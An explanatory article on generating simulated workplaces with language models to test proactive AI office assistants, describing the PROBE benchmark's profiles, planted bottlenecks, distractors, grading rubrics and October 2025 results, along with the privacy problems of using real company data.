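# Generating Simulated Workplaces with Language Models to Test AI Assistants

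## What a generated workplace is and why assistants are tested in one

A generated workplace is an invented professional setting whose people, company, history and documents a language model has written in whole or in part. To test an AI assistant for office work, researchers place it in this setting, hide some work there, and check whether the assistant finds the work and does it.

*Beyond Reactivity* (Pasternak, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from its benchmark, PROBE, a fixed set of test tasks with a scoring method. The assistant receives the emails, calendar entries and documents of a manager in a corporate-finance advisory team. The manager needs a valuation report for a review meeting on Monday. The report depends on a data extract from an outside analytics firm, which sent it in an incompatible format. The manager asked IT support to convert the file and has had no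 reply for three days. The evidence is spread across several documents, mixed in with many unrelated ones, and nobody asks the assistant about the report. A useful assistant would notice that the report is stuck, work out why, and do something about it before Monday.

### Stated requests and unstated work

An assistant of this kind is a productivity agent, a language model that does office work for a person by using tools. A tool is an operation the surrounding software offers the model, such as sending an email, moving a meeting or searching a folder. The model writes out the tool's name and parameters (the details the tool needs), the software carries out the operation and returns the result as text, and the model reads the result before choosing its next step. In the valuation case, the available actions include escalating an unanswered support ticket, which requires the ticket's number,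 a reason and the time frame in which the manager wants a solution. The actions also include approving time sheets and cancelling a redundant meeting, which are normal parts of the manager's job but don't help with the report.

If the manager wrote "please escalate my ticket about the file conversion", the task would be short, because the manager would already have done the difficult part by noticing that Monday's report depends on a file in the wrong format. Pasternak and colleagues call an agent that waits for such instructions reactive, and most of the agents and benchmarks they surveyed in 2025 were reactive. A proactive assistant must find out for itself what needs doing. Pasternak and colleagues divide its work into searching the documents for possible problems, identifying the problem that matters, and resolving it with a suitable action.

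A researcher can test whether an assistant follows a request by writing one instruction and attaching two files. Testing whether it notices something requires a whole office's worth of material, most of it irrelevant. The material has to go back far enough that last week's unanswered message can matter today.

### Why researchers seldom use real company data

Such material is hard to get from real companies. A mailbox contains messages from everyone who wrote to its owner, and few of those people agreed to have their words used in tests. Companies also have reasons to refuse. *WINSYN* (Sutradhar, Krishnaswamy and colleagues, 2026), which describes a system for generating company email, notes that real records are often private, proprietary and subject to compliance rules, so they rarely reach researchers.

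Removing names from real workplace data protects privacy less than one might expect. Spirit Airlines, which shut down in May 2026, agreed to sell Google its internal data, including about 100 million emails and 500 million Microsoft Teams messages, for $10 million. The flight attendants' union objected, as did 121 members of Congress, who warned that a dataset without names or email addresses is not necessarily anonymous (Smalley, 2026, *Lawmakers warn Google could expose Spirit Airlines data*). A bankruptcy judge approved the sale in November. By then, Google had agreed to exclude health, drug-test and disciplinary records, to accept an independent review of the cleaned data, and not to try to re-identify anyone (Smalley, 2026, *Judge signs off on sale of Spirit Airlines’ data to Google*).

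Constantin (2026) reported in *Spirit Airlines data* that the sale agreement also requires the cleaning to preserve referential integrity, so records that pointed to each other before the cleaning must still do so afterwards. Without those links, an archive would be close to useless for testing an assistant, which has to connect a calendar entry to an email and the email to a file. But the same links can help an outsider identify an unnamed employee, and careful cleaning only partly resolves this conflict.

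The law on sharing is also unsettled. Lawmakers in Washington state are pushing a bill that would prohibit the sale of workers' messages even in de-identified form, as Wilkins (2026) reported in *Politicians Scrambling to Ban Companies From Training AI on Your Work Emails*. Even a lawful purchase doesn't guarantee a public test. Google, for example, wants the Spirit archive to train its own models. A benchmark is useful because many groups can run the same tasks and compare results, which requires someone to have the right to share the material.

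Even if a researcher has the archive and permission to use it, someone must still read it and mark the problems in it. That person must understand the business well enough to tell a stalled report from one that its owner quietly dropped. Pasternak and colleagues give this annotation work, along with privacy, as a reason for generating their data instead.

Even a patient annotator cannot be sure of the answer because, as Sutradhar and colleagues point out, relevant context stays in people's heads and in conversations that nobody recorded. An unanswered support ticket in a real mailbox may mean that a report is stuck, or that somebody from IT fixed the problem in person. If an assistant reports something that the annotator missed, the person marking the test cannot reliably tell whether it is a real problem or a false alarm.

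### The Enron and Avocado email collections

Researchers can nevertheless obtain two large collections of real company email. The better known comes from Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001. The US federal energy regulator made the messages public in 2003 while investigating the company. Klimt and Yang (2004), in *Introducing the Enron Corpus*, counted 619,446 messages from 158 users in the raw version. The release included many people who were not under investigation, according to a UC San Diego page on the collection, and most of the people whose messages it contains probably had no part in the wrongdoing. None of them gave informed consent, according to *Searching Personal Collections* (2024), a survey of how people search their own files and mail.

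According to the Library of Congress catalogue entry, the version that circulates among researchers has no attachments and lacks some messages that affected employees asked the distributors to delete. Both gaps matter for a test like the valuation case, where the problem is an attached file and a missing reply is a clue.

*Avocado Research Email Collection* (Oard, Webber and colleagues, 2015) contains emails and attachments from 279 accounts at a defunct information technology company, given the pseudonym Avocado. It holds about two million items, by the count in *Searching Personal Collections*. The collection is newer and larger than Enron's, but its license prevents anyone from building an open benchmark on it. The Linguistic Data Consortium's *Avocado Collection End User Agreement* bars users from redistributing the collection, publicly reproducing any portion of it, "however small",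 or putting work derived from it on a server open to the public. Users may publish synthetic examples that contain no actual information from the collection, so researchers writing about Avocado have to invent their examples.

Both collections also lack much of what an office assistant works with. *OrgForge* (Flynt, 2026), a paper on simulating companies to produce test documents, points out that neither includes the support tickets, incident reports, customer records and financial records that would have surrounded the mail. (Flynt describes Avocado as email alone, which is slightly too strict, because the Outlook files behind it are of a type that also stores calendar entries and contacts.) Flynt also objects that the Enron collection is two decades old and shows a single, pathological company. The Enron collection has no known tasks either. *Searching Personal Collections* says it has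 "neither queries nor relevance judgments", meaning that it has no list of things a user wanted to find and no marks to show which messages would satisfy each request.

### Three ways to obtain a test workplace

A researcher who needs a simulated workplace can adapt real data, write it by hand, or have a language model generate it. Many projects mix these methods.

Adapting real data keeps the way people actually write to each other and the working relationships behind the messages, but it also keeps the gaps in the data. *EmailBench* (2026), a test of email assistants that starts from the Enron collection, still needed invented messages, calendar events, contacts and tasks. Companies with money can buy richer data. Surge AI, a data company, buys the archives of failed startups to build environments in which agents practise office tasks, according to MIT Technology Review's reporting as summarised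 in *MIT Technology Review Reports Rise of Startup Data Sales to AI Labs* (2026). The magazine also noted that no company has released tests comparing training on real archives with the alternatives.

In another form of adaptation, OpenAI asked contractors to upload work from past and current jobs, along with the request that prompted it, as Outlook Business reported in *OpenAI Asks Contractors to Upload Real-World Work to Train Next-Gen AI Agents*. It also gave them a tool for removing confidential details. The original request supplies a known task, which an archive alone lacks. The request is less useful for testing a proactive assistant, which has to act without one.

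Writing a workplace by hand gives the most control, because an expert who writes both the question and the evidence for it knows the right answer and can choose a problem that a professional would recognise. But the work is laborious, and the result fits only one trade. Sutradhar and colleagues make this criticism of HERB, a benchmark of search through a software company's records. Human experts write its questions and workflows, and a language model then fills in the evidence, so every answer is traceable, but adapting the design to another industry would take substantial expert rework. They also criticise DRBench, which tests the writing of research reports based on company files, because the facts planted in its chats and emails never conflict, whereas real discussions change course. Sutradhar and colleagues are presenting a rival system, but anyone can inspect the design choices they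 criticise. Hand-building can also extend to the office software, as in TheAgentCompany, a simulated software firm with its own tickets, chat and code.

A generated workplace lacks the authenticity of a real archive but has most of the other properties that researchers want in a test. The language model that writes the workplace, called the generator model to distinguish it from the model under test, can write about a bank as easily as about a software firm. Researchers can publish the result because it contains no one's real email. They can also set the size of the company and the difficulty of the problem in advance. Most importantly, they can decide what has gone wrong before any document about it exists, so they know the correct answer with a certainty that a real archive can't provide.

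Generated documents are not guaranteed to be realistic or consistent with each other, because language models make up details. Flynt warns that a chat message, a ticket and an invoice may give contradictory facts about the same incident, and an assistant can then lose marks for reading them correctly. The prose may also miss how people in offices behave. Sutradhar and colleagues say their system concentrates on cause, effect and consistency, and does not explicitly model things like response times or the unspoken commitment in a reply that reads "sounds good". A generated workplace can also still have ties to real people, since its seed can be a real person's professional profile, as in PROBE.

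### The parts of a generated workplace

Methods of generation vary a good deal, but the same parts recur. The valuation case has all of them.

| Part | What it is | In the valuation case |
|---|---|---|
| Persona | A short description of one person, the seed from which the workplace grows | A qualified accountant who manages corporate-finance deals |
| Workplace profile | A structured description grown from the persona: role, colleagues, reporting line, priorities, available actions | The manager's superior, junior staff, clients and suppliers, current deadlines, and the list of possible actions |
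| Hidden record | The true facts and events behind the documents, which the assistant never sees | The wrong file format, the three-day wait, and a list of the documents that reveal them |
| Artefacts | Everything the assistant can read: emails, chat messages, calendar entries, files, business records | The manager's emails, calendar entries and text documents |
| Planted task | The work or question that the researchers set for the assistant | Finding out that the report is stuck and getting it moving before Monday |
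| Grader | The procedure that compares the assistant's answer with the hidden record | A check of the documents found, the cause named and the action chosen |

Pasternak and colleagues call the workplace profile a "world model", a term with other meanings elsewhere in AI research. They call the planted problem a "bottleneck", meaning a specific problem that blocks someone's work and that the assistant must find and resolve. An "evidence document" is an artefact that reveals part of the bottleneck, and a "distractor" is a plausible artefact unrelated to it. In the valuation case, a message about the unanswered IT ticket would be an evidence document, and an invitation to the weekly team meeting would be a distractor.

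The test depends on keeping the hidden record separate from the artefacts. The researchers write the artefacts from the record and mark the assistant's work against it, while the assistant has to reconstruct the relevant part of the record from scattered documents. A good record can also show that something did not happen. In Flynt's design, the record establishes that a silent customer sent no email because nothing in the simulated company called for one, whereas a gap in the Enron mail could just as well be a deletion.

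Some workplaces include simulated colleagues, language models that play co-workers and reply to the assistant's messages. Two correct descriptions of a stuck report rarely use the same words, so many graders use a model judge, a language model that marks answers against a rubric (a written list of what a good answer must contain). A model judge can make mistakes, so its marks need checking against human ones.

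### What researchers need to check

An assistant's score in a simulated workplace is informative only if the workplace is realistic. The documents should agree on names, dates and the causes of events, and the simulated employees should write, delay and leave things out roughly as real ones do. Otherwise the assistant may do well on mail that no company produces, or fail because of confusions that no company would have.

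The workplaces must also vary. A generator model can produce a thousand offices with different company names in which the same sort of manager waits for the same sort of approval. Such a test contains far fewer than a thousand independent tasks, and a high score on it is weak evidence that the assistant would do well in a new office.

Finally, each task must be solvable, but only by the intended reasoning. The artefacts must contain enough evidence to reach the answer, and the grader must accept any other answer that is equally good. The artefacts must also be free of shortcuts, which are patterns left by the generation process that give the answer away. For example, if the generator model put an exact ticket number in every evidence document and in no distractor, an assistant could find the evidence by looking for ticket numbers, without learning why the report was late.

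Removing every ambiguity would make the marking easier but the workplace less realistic. In a real office, two people may disagree about why a report is late without anyone ever finding out who was right.

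## Generating the person, the company and the reporting lines

The generator model first expands a persona into a workplace profile, which later steps use to determine who writes to whom, about what, and with what authority. Mistakes in the profile carry over into the documents. If the profile gives an employee two managers, for example, the emails may show both of them answering the same holiday request.

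### PROBE's three profile prompts

PROBE's personas come from LinkedIn profiles and contain a person's workplace, role and professional summary. Pasternak and colleagues put this information into a series of prompts for GPT-4.1, their generator model. Each prompt is a template that a program fills in, and it specifies output in JSON, a text format with named fields that software can read. Three of the prompts build the person and the company.

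| Prompt | Information supplied | Fields requested | Effect of the difficulty setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organisation structure | Name, occupation, location, summary | Company name and type, department, team size, number of direct reports, manager's title, key processes, typical meetings | None |
| Personal context | Name, occupation, summary, difficulty | Work style, goals, constraints, communication preferences, tools, most productive time of day, biggest challenges | Easy: simple preferences, few constraints. Medium: some competing priorities. Hard: many competing priorities, significant constraints |
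| Relationships | Name, occupation, location, summary, difficulty | For each contact: name, job title, type, how the two work together, state of the relationship, frequency of contact | Easy: 3–5 clearly defined contacts. Medium: 5–8 with some overlapping duties. Hard: 8–12 with complex interdependencies |

Because the organisation prompt has no difficulty setting, an "easy" employee can work in as complicated a company as a "hard" one. The other two prompts set difficulty mostly through adjectives. For example, the hard version of the personal-context prompt calls for "nuanced preferences", and the interpretation of that phrase depends on the generator model. The number of contacts is the only part of the difficulty setting that is easy to check.

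As printed, the three prompts also each contain the persona but not the answers to the other two. The prompt for listing contacts, for example, doesn't include the team size or manager's title that the model produced earlier. The prompts therefore allow a team of five with seven direct reports. Only the later prompt for writing the planted problem combines the three parts.

### The published example

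Pasternak and colleagues print one complete profile, marked "hard", of the manager in the valuation case. The manager works in a team of 16 at a real professional-services firm, reports to a director and has ten kinds of regular meeting. The personal context lists seven current priorities and six ongoing difficulties, such as getting timely input from other teams. There are 17 contacts: a line manager, two colleagues, two direct reports, two mentees, three clients, three internal stakeholders, two suppliers and two partners in other departments.

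Each contact has a sentence of shared history with the manager, and most of these sentences describe some friction. One client is tense about a delayed regulatory approval, another disputes the fees, and a junior employee is struggling with the workload. The planted problem builds on this history. The manager already has to raise data-quality issues with a contact at an outside analytics firm, and that contact's team sends the file in the wrong format.

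The example does not match the printed prompts. At the hard setting, the relationships prompt specifies 8 to 12 contacts, at least five fewer than the example contains. The prompt allows five types of contact (colleague, client, manager, stakeholder and collaborator), but the example also has direct reports, vendors, mentees and cross-functional partners. The example's contacts have no job title field, although the prompt specifies one and later prompts insert it. The organisation part of the example leaves out the number of direct reports. A generator model can fail to follow an instruction about length, but so many fields differ that the example probably came from a different version of the prompts. Rerunning the printed prompts is therefore likely to produce somewhat different profiles.

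### Adding habits and files

PROBE's profile covers how the manager works and with whom, but contains little about how the manager keeps files. The profile is enough when the assistant receives a ready-made set of documents, but an assistant working on somebody's computer has to look for files where that person would have put them.

Ge, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Computers at Scale for Long-Horizon Productivity Simulation*, expand a persona (a description of a type of person) into the contents of an invented person's computer. The persona in their worked example has no name or employer and is a financial adviser who wants to use long-term market forecasts to balance shares and bonds.

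The generator model first turns this into a user profile. The profile gives the adviser a name, a firm in Denver, 16 years of experience, a work history from 2024 onwards, five current projects, and colleagues who include a manager, a junior associate and a compliance officer. It also describes the adviser's habits. The adviser drafts analysis in Excel before writing it up, saves a dated copy before making large changes, keeps the source PDFs, and gives files descriptive names with version numbers. The adviser is tidy but sometimes lets several versions of a spreadsheet pile up.

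The next stage turns the profile into a filesystem policy, a set of rules about where files go. In the example, the computer has been in use since November 2022. System files are on one drive and work is on another, with separate folders for client work, research and model portfolios. The policy also sets a naming style, with samples such as "AllocationModel_v2.xlsx".

The model uses the profile and the policy to plan a list of files, giving each one a location, type, description, date and origin. The adviser's list includes a first draft of a conservative investment model from February 2025 and a revision from July, stored in the same folder. The plan also records which files build on others. An agent writes the contents only after the planning is done. The 1,000 computers that Ge and colleagues made contain an average of about 112 files each.

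A trait can weaken or disappear between these stages. The adviser's profile mentions the occasional pile of unarchived versions, but the printed policy includes only the tidiness and the consistent names. Anyone who wants realistic untidiness in the finished workplace has to check that it is still there after each stage. The experiments by Ge and colleagues measure how well agents work on the finished computers, but don't test whether real advisers keep their files this way.

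### One person's contacts or a whole workforce

PROBE and Synthetic Computers both generate one person and the people around that person. This takes little work, but neither generates the company as a whole. In PROBE's example, the profile names only five people in the manager's own department. If the team of 16 includes the manager, ten of its members have no names, jobs or managers. In the Synthetic Computers example, the size of the adviser's office appears only in the background notes for the simulated managing director who runs it.

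Generating only one employee's contacts is enough for a single mailbox, but not if the assistant has to work out who can approve a payment while the manager is on leave, or if researchers want to test the same assistant on a second employee. The generator model would then have to invent the missing people while writing each document, and the documents might contradict each other.

The email-generation system of Sutradhar and colleagues creates a roster of 20 to 25 employees, each with a role, team, responsibilities, background, personality and skills. It also creates a separate plain-text description of who reports to whom. Later stages use this description to guide how they assign work and to choose the senior employees who start the project.

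AutoBuddy-Bench, the benchmark in *AutoBuddy* (Chen, Madrigal Diaz and colleagues, 2026), generates an entire workforce from an exact population plan. The generator starts with dated employment histories, then adds each position's duties, the employees' names and accounts, their projects, the company's outside contacts and finally the access rights. These rights follow the employment history, so an employee who moved from finance to sales in April could lose access to the payroll folder on the day of the move.

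Dated jobs support tasks that a circle of contacts could not. Eight of the 120 tasks in AutoBuddy-Bench require an employee to report headcount, the wage bill, and who has joined and left. The same company provides workspaces for 44 employees. Other benchmarks have only some of these features. According to *WorkWorlds* (2026), APEX-Agents, a benchmark built around projects, gives every task the same pool of material, regardless of the user. EnterpriseBench limits what each role can see but has no dates.

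*The Era by Eon Benchmark* (Gruenbaum, Porat and colleagues, 2026) also begins with the workforce. Each employee has a manager, a position on a job ladder, a hire date, and a country with its own holidays and working hours. The generator keeps some employees who have left, along with the records they created, because companies regularly have to deal with former employees' files and accounts. Ordinary code produces these people from a random seed, without a language model. *Generating a Consistent Enterprise* (2026) describes a very similar generator that can produce companies of 10 to 20,000 employees. For the largest companies, code has a clear advantage because it applies the same rules to every employee.

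AutoBuddy-Bench takes more engineering work than PROBE, which builds its person and company with three prompts. AutoBuddy-Bench uses 22 stages to build the whole workplace, including six for positions.

### Checking an org chart

Software can check the reporting lines before the generator model writes any emails. A sound org chart is a mathematical structure called an arborescence. *Measuring leadership and productivity in an organisational structure* (2025) uses the definition that an arborescence has one person at the top and exactly one path from that person down to everybody else.

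*Bounded Structural Model Finding with Symbolic Data Constraints* (2026), a paper on generating data that satisfies formal rules, uses a small company as its example. In that company, an employee has at most one manager, the chief executive has none, and the management relation contains no loops. These rules would still allow a second employee with no manager, so a test workplace needs a slightly stricter set:

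- **One manager each.** Everyone except the head of the company has exactly one manager, who is also on the chart.
- **No loops.** Following the managers upwards from any employee leads to the head.
- **Team sizes that add up.** The stated number of direct reports matches the number of people who report to that manager, and the stated headcount matches the number of employees listed.
- **Authority that matches title.** Nobody reports to someone more junior or can approve more money than their own manager.

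Suppose a generator model has written the following chart for a small distribution company, with a stated headcount of eight.

| Employee | Title | Reports to | Stated direct reports | Can approve up to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaeze | Managing director | Nobody | 2 | £500,000 |
| Bruno | Finance director | Adaeze | 2 | £50,000 |
| Chiara | Operations director | Adaeze | 1 | £50,000 |
| Dmitri | Accounts manager | Bruno | 1 | £5,000 |
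| Elif | Accounts assistant | Dmitri and Chiara | 0 | £20,000 |
| Farid | Warehouse manager | Greta | 1 | £5,000 |
| Greta | Shift supervisor | Farid | 0 | £1,000 |

The chart lists only seven people, and Elif has two managers. Deleting Elif's line to Chiara leaves six reporting lines, the right number for seven people, and everyone except Adaeze, the head of the company, then has exactly one manager. The chart is still broken, because Farid and Greta report to each other and neither is connected to Adaeze. Counting the lines does not reveal this, so the program has to follow each person's managers upwards and check that it reaches Adaeze within six steps.

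The stated team sizes help with the repair. Greta should have no direct reports, so Farid's line to Greta is probably the wrong one. A warehouse manager would not normally report to a shift supervisor either, and the natural correction is to move Farid under Chiara. Bruno should have two direct reports but has only one, which suggests that the missing eighth employee works in finance. Chiara's total of one direct report matched the stated size in the original chart only by accident, because the report was Elif instead of Farid.

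The approval limits contain one further error. Elif, an accounts assistant, can approve £20,000, four times as much as Dmitri. An AI assistant under test that needed approval for an £18,000 invoice could reasonably send it to Elif because of the limit, or to Bruno because of the title. A grader that accepted only one of these answers would be unfair.

The check on authority should produce a warning, not an automatic rejection, because some real companies give a specialist more authority than a manager. Real employees often answer to a project leader as well as a line manager. A generator can include this by storing the second reporting line in a separate field, where it doesn't interfere with the other checks.

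Published systems run only some of these checks. The checks that Sutradhar and colleagues list compare work assignments with the reporting hierarchy but do not test the hierarchy itself. In OrgForge, Flynt's company simulator, a program rejects any proposed event that involves someone who is neither on the org chart nor among the external contacts, but this rule does not show whether the chart is sound. PROBE's example is too small for most of the checks. It has one line manager and two direct reports, so readers cannot verify a team of 16 because most of its members were never created.

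### Using real people's profiles as seeds

A real profile can supply details that a generator model might not produce, such as an unusual mix of qualifications or twenty years with the same type of client. But using one also attaches invented tensions to real people and firms. PROBE's published example names a real firm and includes a summary that reads as if the manager wrote it, including exam results. The generator model then adds strained clients, an overworked junior and a report that may miss its review. A reader who identified the manager could not tell which of these things had happened.

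Ayoobi, Shahriar and Mukherjee (2023), in *The Looming Threat of Fake and LLM-generated LinkedIn Profiles*, collected the underlying dataset to train software that detects fake accounts. Only 1,800 of its 3,600 profiles are legitimate. Of the rest, 600 are fake accounts from LinkedIn, and ChatGPT wrote the other 1,200.

The researchers gathered the LinkedIn profiles over nine months, up to February 2023. They took only what any user could see without connecting to the profile's owner, including workplace, location, summary, experience, education and skills. They found the fake profiles through complaints on LinkedIn, reports from users and searches for companies that had padded their staff numbers with invented employees. They then reviewed these profiles by hand.

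They release the dataset publicly, although they note that LinkedIn's policies restrict automated collection. The owners had made these details visible on a networking site, but that does not mean they agreed to appear in a test with fictional problems at work.

The manager's name in PROBE's example may be invented, since names are not among the fields that Ayoobi and colleagues list. But changing a name gives limited protection. Ayoobi and colleagues describe an earlier method for finding copied profiles, which treats the details that return the fewest search results as identifying their owner. A distinctive sentence from a public summary could identify someone in the same way.

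Pasternak and colleagues describe their seeds as real-world profiles, but in their account of the method they do not mention removing the dataset's fake and ChatGPT-written profiles. If they sampled evenly from the whole dataset, about half the seeds would not be genuine. This would expose fewer real people, but there would be less reason to expect variety, because some of the fake accounts share identical summaries and ChatGPT wrote its profiles from standard instructions. A fake profile can also name a real employer, so using one could still expose a real firm.

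Some researchers avoid this problem by withholding their data. Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2026) built 852 tasks for *EnterpriseClawBench* from real workplace sessions and did not release them because they contain internal company material. Others start from invented seeds. A prompt in *MMEnterprise-Bench* (2026) requires the company to be "invented, not a real company" and supplies a list of names already used. Real firms can still appear in the details. The invented adviser in the Synthetic Computers example relies on forecasts from Vanguard, the investment company, and has an invented contact there.

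Researchers could compromise by keeping the occupation, sector and career stage from a real profile and replacing the name, the employer and the wording of the summary. This would preserve much of the variety while removing the most identifying details. They would still need to check whether a real firm already uses the new company name.

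## Planting a hidden problem, the evidence for it and the action that solves it

After PROBE's generator model writes a workplace profile, it generates a problem for the person in it. It then writes a few documents that reveal the problem, many that do not, and a list of actions the assistant may take. Pasternak and colleagues define the test formally because grading requires knowing exactly which documents reveal the problem and which action solves it.

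### The formal definition

In their definition, a bottleneck is an issue that is critically important to the person, that somebody can act on, and that a finite set of documents is enough to identify. For a given workplace profile and bottleneck b, a function f labels each document d, with f(d) = 1 if d conveys the bottleneck and f(d) = 0 otherwise. A single test is the tuple S = (T, K, A, P, b).

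| Symbol | Meaning | In the valuation case |
|---|---|---|
| b | The bottleneck | A data file in the wrong format and an unanswered request to convert it |
| T | The evidence documents, for which f(d) = 1 | The few documents that reveal the problem |
| K | The distractors, for which f(d) = 0 | Everything else in the manager's files |
| A | The available actions | 26 actions, from approving time sheets to escalating a ticket |
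| P | The parameters that each action needs | For the escalation: ticket number, reason, desired time frame |

The assistant receives all the documents, D = T ∪ K, without the labels, together with the actions and their parameters. It must return the documents it takes to be evidence (T̂), a description of the bottleneck (b̂), one action from the list (â), and values for that action's parameters (p̂). The answer is unique because exactly one action in A resolves b and no two tests share the same evidence set.

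A document's label comes from the prompt that produced it. A distractor that happens to mention Monday's review meeting still counts as a distractor, and an assistant that returns it loses marks.

### From one problem to about 80 documents

The bottleneck prompt contains the persona, the company, some of the contacts, and the person's work style, goals and constraints. It calls for one problem, described in two or three sentences. The problem must be urgent and involve named contacts and a specific document, meeting or deadline. It must also be possible to discover by searching and solve by acting. In the prompt's sample answer, the manager needs an updated list of priorities for a product review next Tuesday, but another team's estimates are still missing from five numbered tickets.

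Another version of the prompt generates several problems at once and requires them to vary in type, urgency and the people involved. Pasternak and colleagues made 1,000 tests from 235 personas, about four each, so most personas needed more than one problem. Each test uses only one problem, and the later prompts list the others as subjects to avoid.

Next, the generator model plans the evidence. The prompt specifies a number of documents and requires each to show a different aspect of the problem, so that together they cover all of it. For each document, the plan gives its type, the aspect it covers, the facts it must include, its author and how somebody might find it. In the valuation case, a plan could put the wrong file format in an email from the analytics firm, the deadline in a calendar entry and the unanswered ticket in a progress memo.

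Separate prompts then produce the emails, calendar entries and longer documents. Each prompt contains the full description of the problem and the aspect that the document should show, so the generator model could reveal the whole problem in a single email, and the assistant would not need to combine sources. Pasternak and colleagues say only that they "often" distribute the evidence across several documents. A model is also prompted to score each piece of evidence from 1 to 10 and check for hints of other bottlenecks, but the prompt sets no pass mark.

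An average test has about 79 documents and 108,000 tokens (words or parts of words). Of these documents, 75 are distractors, which leaves about four as evidence. The distractor prompts suggest routine subjects such as status updates, training, social events and company announcements, and forbid any evidence of a bottleneck. An assistant could easily dismiss such material, so another prompt adds names, numbers, jargon and signs of urgency to make the distractors look more like evidence.

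Evidence and distractor documents are supposed to be similar in length, but the prompts specify 200–400 words for an evidence email and 150–300 for a distractor. If the generator model follows these instructions, any email longer than 300 words is evidence.

### Writing the actions

The generator model writes the actions after the problem. The prompt lists 20 categories of action, such as sending an email, delegating a task, requesting access and escalating an issue to a manager. Exactly one action must solve the bottleneck, and the others must be realistic office work that definitely does not solve it. No action may name a person or company from the problem, because the name would give away the answer. At the hard setting, the descriptions should also be vague, and the actions' identifiers should not contain the problem's keywords.

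Each action has preconditions, the names of its required parameters and a field that records which bottleneck it solves, if any. This field is the answer key for the choice of action, and the published example omits it.

The grader also needs the correct parameter values. The only printed prompt that produces them is separate from the action prompt and has the generator model write a checklist of what to search for, what to notice, and which action to take with which details. As printed, this prompt includes only the first eight available actions. The escalation in the valuation case is 21st on the list, so the model could not have chosen it from this prompt unless the actions were in a different order at that stage.

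### Solving the valuation case

The manager is stuck on a report estimating the value of non-performing loans, which are loans that borrowers have stopped repaying. The analytics firm sent its data in the format of SAS, a statistics program, instead of Excel, and IT has not answered the conversion ticket for three days.

The published list does not mark the correct action, but a reader can find it by elimination. These are the closest candidates:

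| Listed action | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Escalate an unresolved technical support ticket | The ticket is overdue and is holding up the report | Depends on IT acting before Monday |
| Ask the central finance team again for reference data | Its preconditions are an unanswered request and a close deadline | The finance team did not supply the file |
| Message the client liaison about outstanding information | Somebody has failed to reply | The analytics firm is a supplier, and its file has already arrived |
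| Request access to new analytics tools | One of them might open a SAS file | Needs a manager's approval, and the tools may not read SAS |
| Email stakeholders about the status of deliverables | Warns the reviewers of a delay | The file remains unusable |

Escalation is the best of the 26, provided that the assistant asks for a solution before the review.

The wording of this action also gives the assistant a clue. The example is marked "hard", yet the action's identifier shares the words "support ticket" with the description of the problem. An assistant could read the list of actions, notice the item about an unresolved ticket, and search the documents for tickets. Pasternak and colleagues had another model check a small sample of tests for giveaways, but the example they published contains this one.

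A real manager would have more options. The obvious one is to ask the analytics firm that produced the extract to resend it in Excel, since the manager already deals with a contact there about data quality. The manager also has contacts in the valuations and technology consulting teams, and one of them may have SAS. Free data-analysis software can also read many SAS files, so an assistant that can run code might be able to convert the extract.

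None of these options is on the list. Escalation is the single right answer only among the 26 actions the generator model wrote. An assistant that would have contacted the supplier first gets the same mark for choosing escalation as one that could think of nothing better. The test measures whether an assistant can recognise a workable solution, which is easier than coming up with one.

### Scoring the answer

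The grader marks the search, the identification of the bottleneck and the action separately. The search score, F1, combines precision, the share of returned documents that are evidence, with recall, the share of the evidence that the assistant returned:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a test has four evidence documents and the assistant returns five documents, three of which are evidence. Its precision is 0.60, its recall is 0.75 and its F1 is 0.67.

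A model judge grades the description of the bottleneck. The grader checks whether the assistant chose the right action, and the model judge then grades the action's parameters.

| Score | Bottleneck | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | All details are correct | Right action with all critical parameters |
| 0.5 | All essential details are correct, but some others are wrong or missing | Right action with most critical parameters |
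| 0 | Any essential detail is wrong, missing or too vague | Wrong action, or critical parameters missing |

The essential details are whose work has stopped, which task it is, who or what is stopping it, and the root cause. The deadline, the systems involved, the mechanism and the wider effects are not essential.

Even the essential details can be ambiguous. In the valuation case, the analytics firm sent the wrong format and IT didn't answer the ticket, so either could be the party holding up the report, and either failure could be the root cause. An assistant could reasonably blame only IT and still score zero under the rubric.

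The rubric for parameters is also imprecise. The judge's prompt defines "most" critical parameters as 70–90% of them, but the escalation has only three required parameters. If all three are critical, an assistant that gets two right falls just below that range, at 67%, and the judge has to decide whether that earns half a mark.

To check the model judge, two people marked 100 randomly selected outputs from GPT-4.1. The judge agreed with them nearly as well as they agreed with each other. Raw agreement was 81% between the judge and people and 85% between the two people, and Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for chance, was 0.62 and 0.70 respectively. Because the outputs all came from one model, the check does not show whether the judge is equally fair to models that describe problems in a different style.

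### Results from October 2025

Pasternak and colleagues published their first results in October 2025. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 had the best score for the action, which they report as end-to-end performance, at 0.40.

| Model | Search (F1) | Bottleneck | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.65 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.51 | 0.43 | 0.40 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.46 | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.47 | 0.43 | 0.36 |
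| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.19 | 0.42 | 0.20 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.29 | 0.04 | 0.19 |
| Kimi K2 | 0.18 | 0.40 | 0.18 |
| GPT-OSS-120b | 0.13 | 0.35 | 0.11 |

An assistant can earn marks for the action without a correct diagnosis, so the label "end-to-end" overstates what the last column measures. DeepSeek-R1 scored only 0.04 for identifying bottlenecks, since it described them in general terms, but 0.19 for acting on them. GPT-4.1-mini, by contrast, described the bottleneck about as well as GPT-5 but returned few of the right documents and scored half as much as GPT-5 for its actions. Pasternak and colleagues describe such diagnoses as "right for the wrong reasons".

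Pasternak and colleagues also tested three agent frameworks, which are programs that organise a model's work into steps such as planning, searching and reviewing. The frameworks ran on GPT-5-mini, which performed about as well as GPT-5 when tested alone. None of the frameworks scored above 0.11 for the action. The models tested alone were given every document, whereas the frameworks had to retrieve documents with search tools. The researchers attribute the low scores largely to this difference, because it is hard to write a search query for a problem one has not yet noticed.

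When models failed to identify the bottleneck, the most common error was a wrong root cause, which appeared in 65% of Claude Opus 4.1's failures, 85% of Kimi K2's and an average of 74% across five models. The models named the wrong person in 47–78% of failures and got the deadline wrong or left it out in 35–53%. One failure could include several of these errors. Some of the errors about people and causes may come from ambiguity like that in the valuation case, but the published breakdown doesn't show how many.

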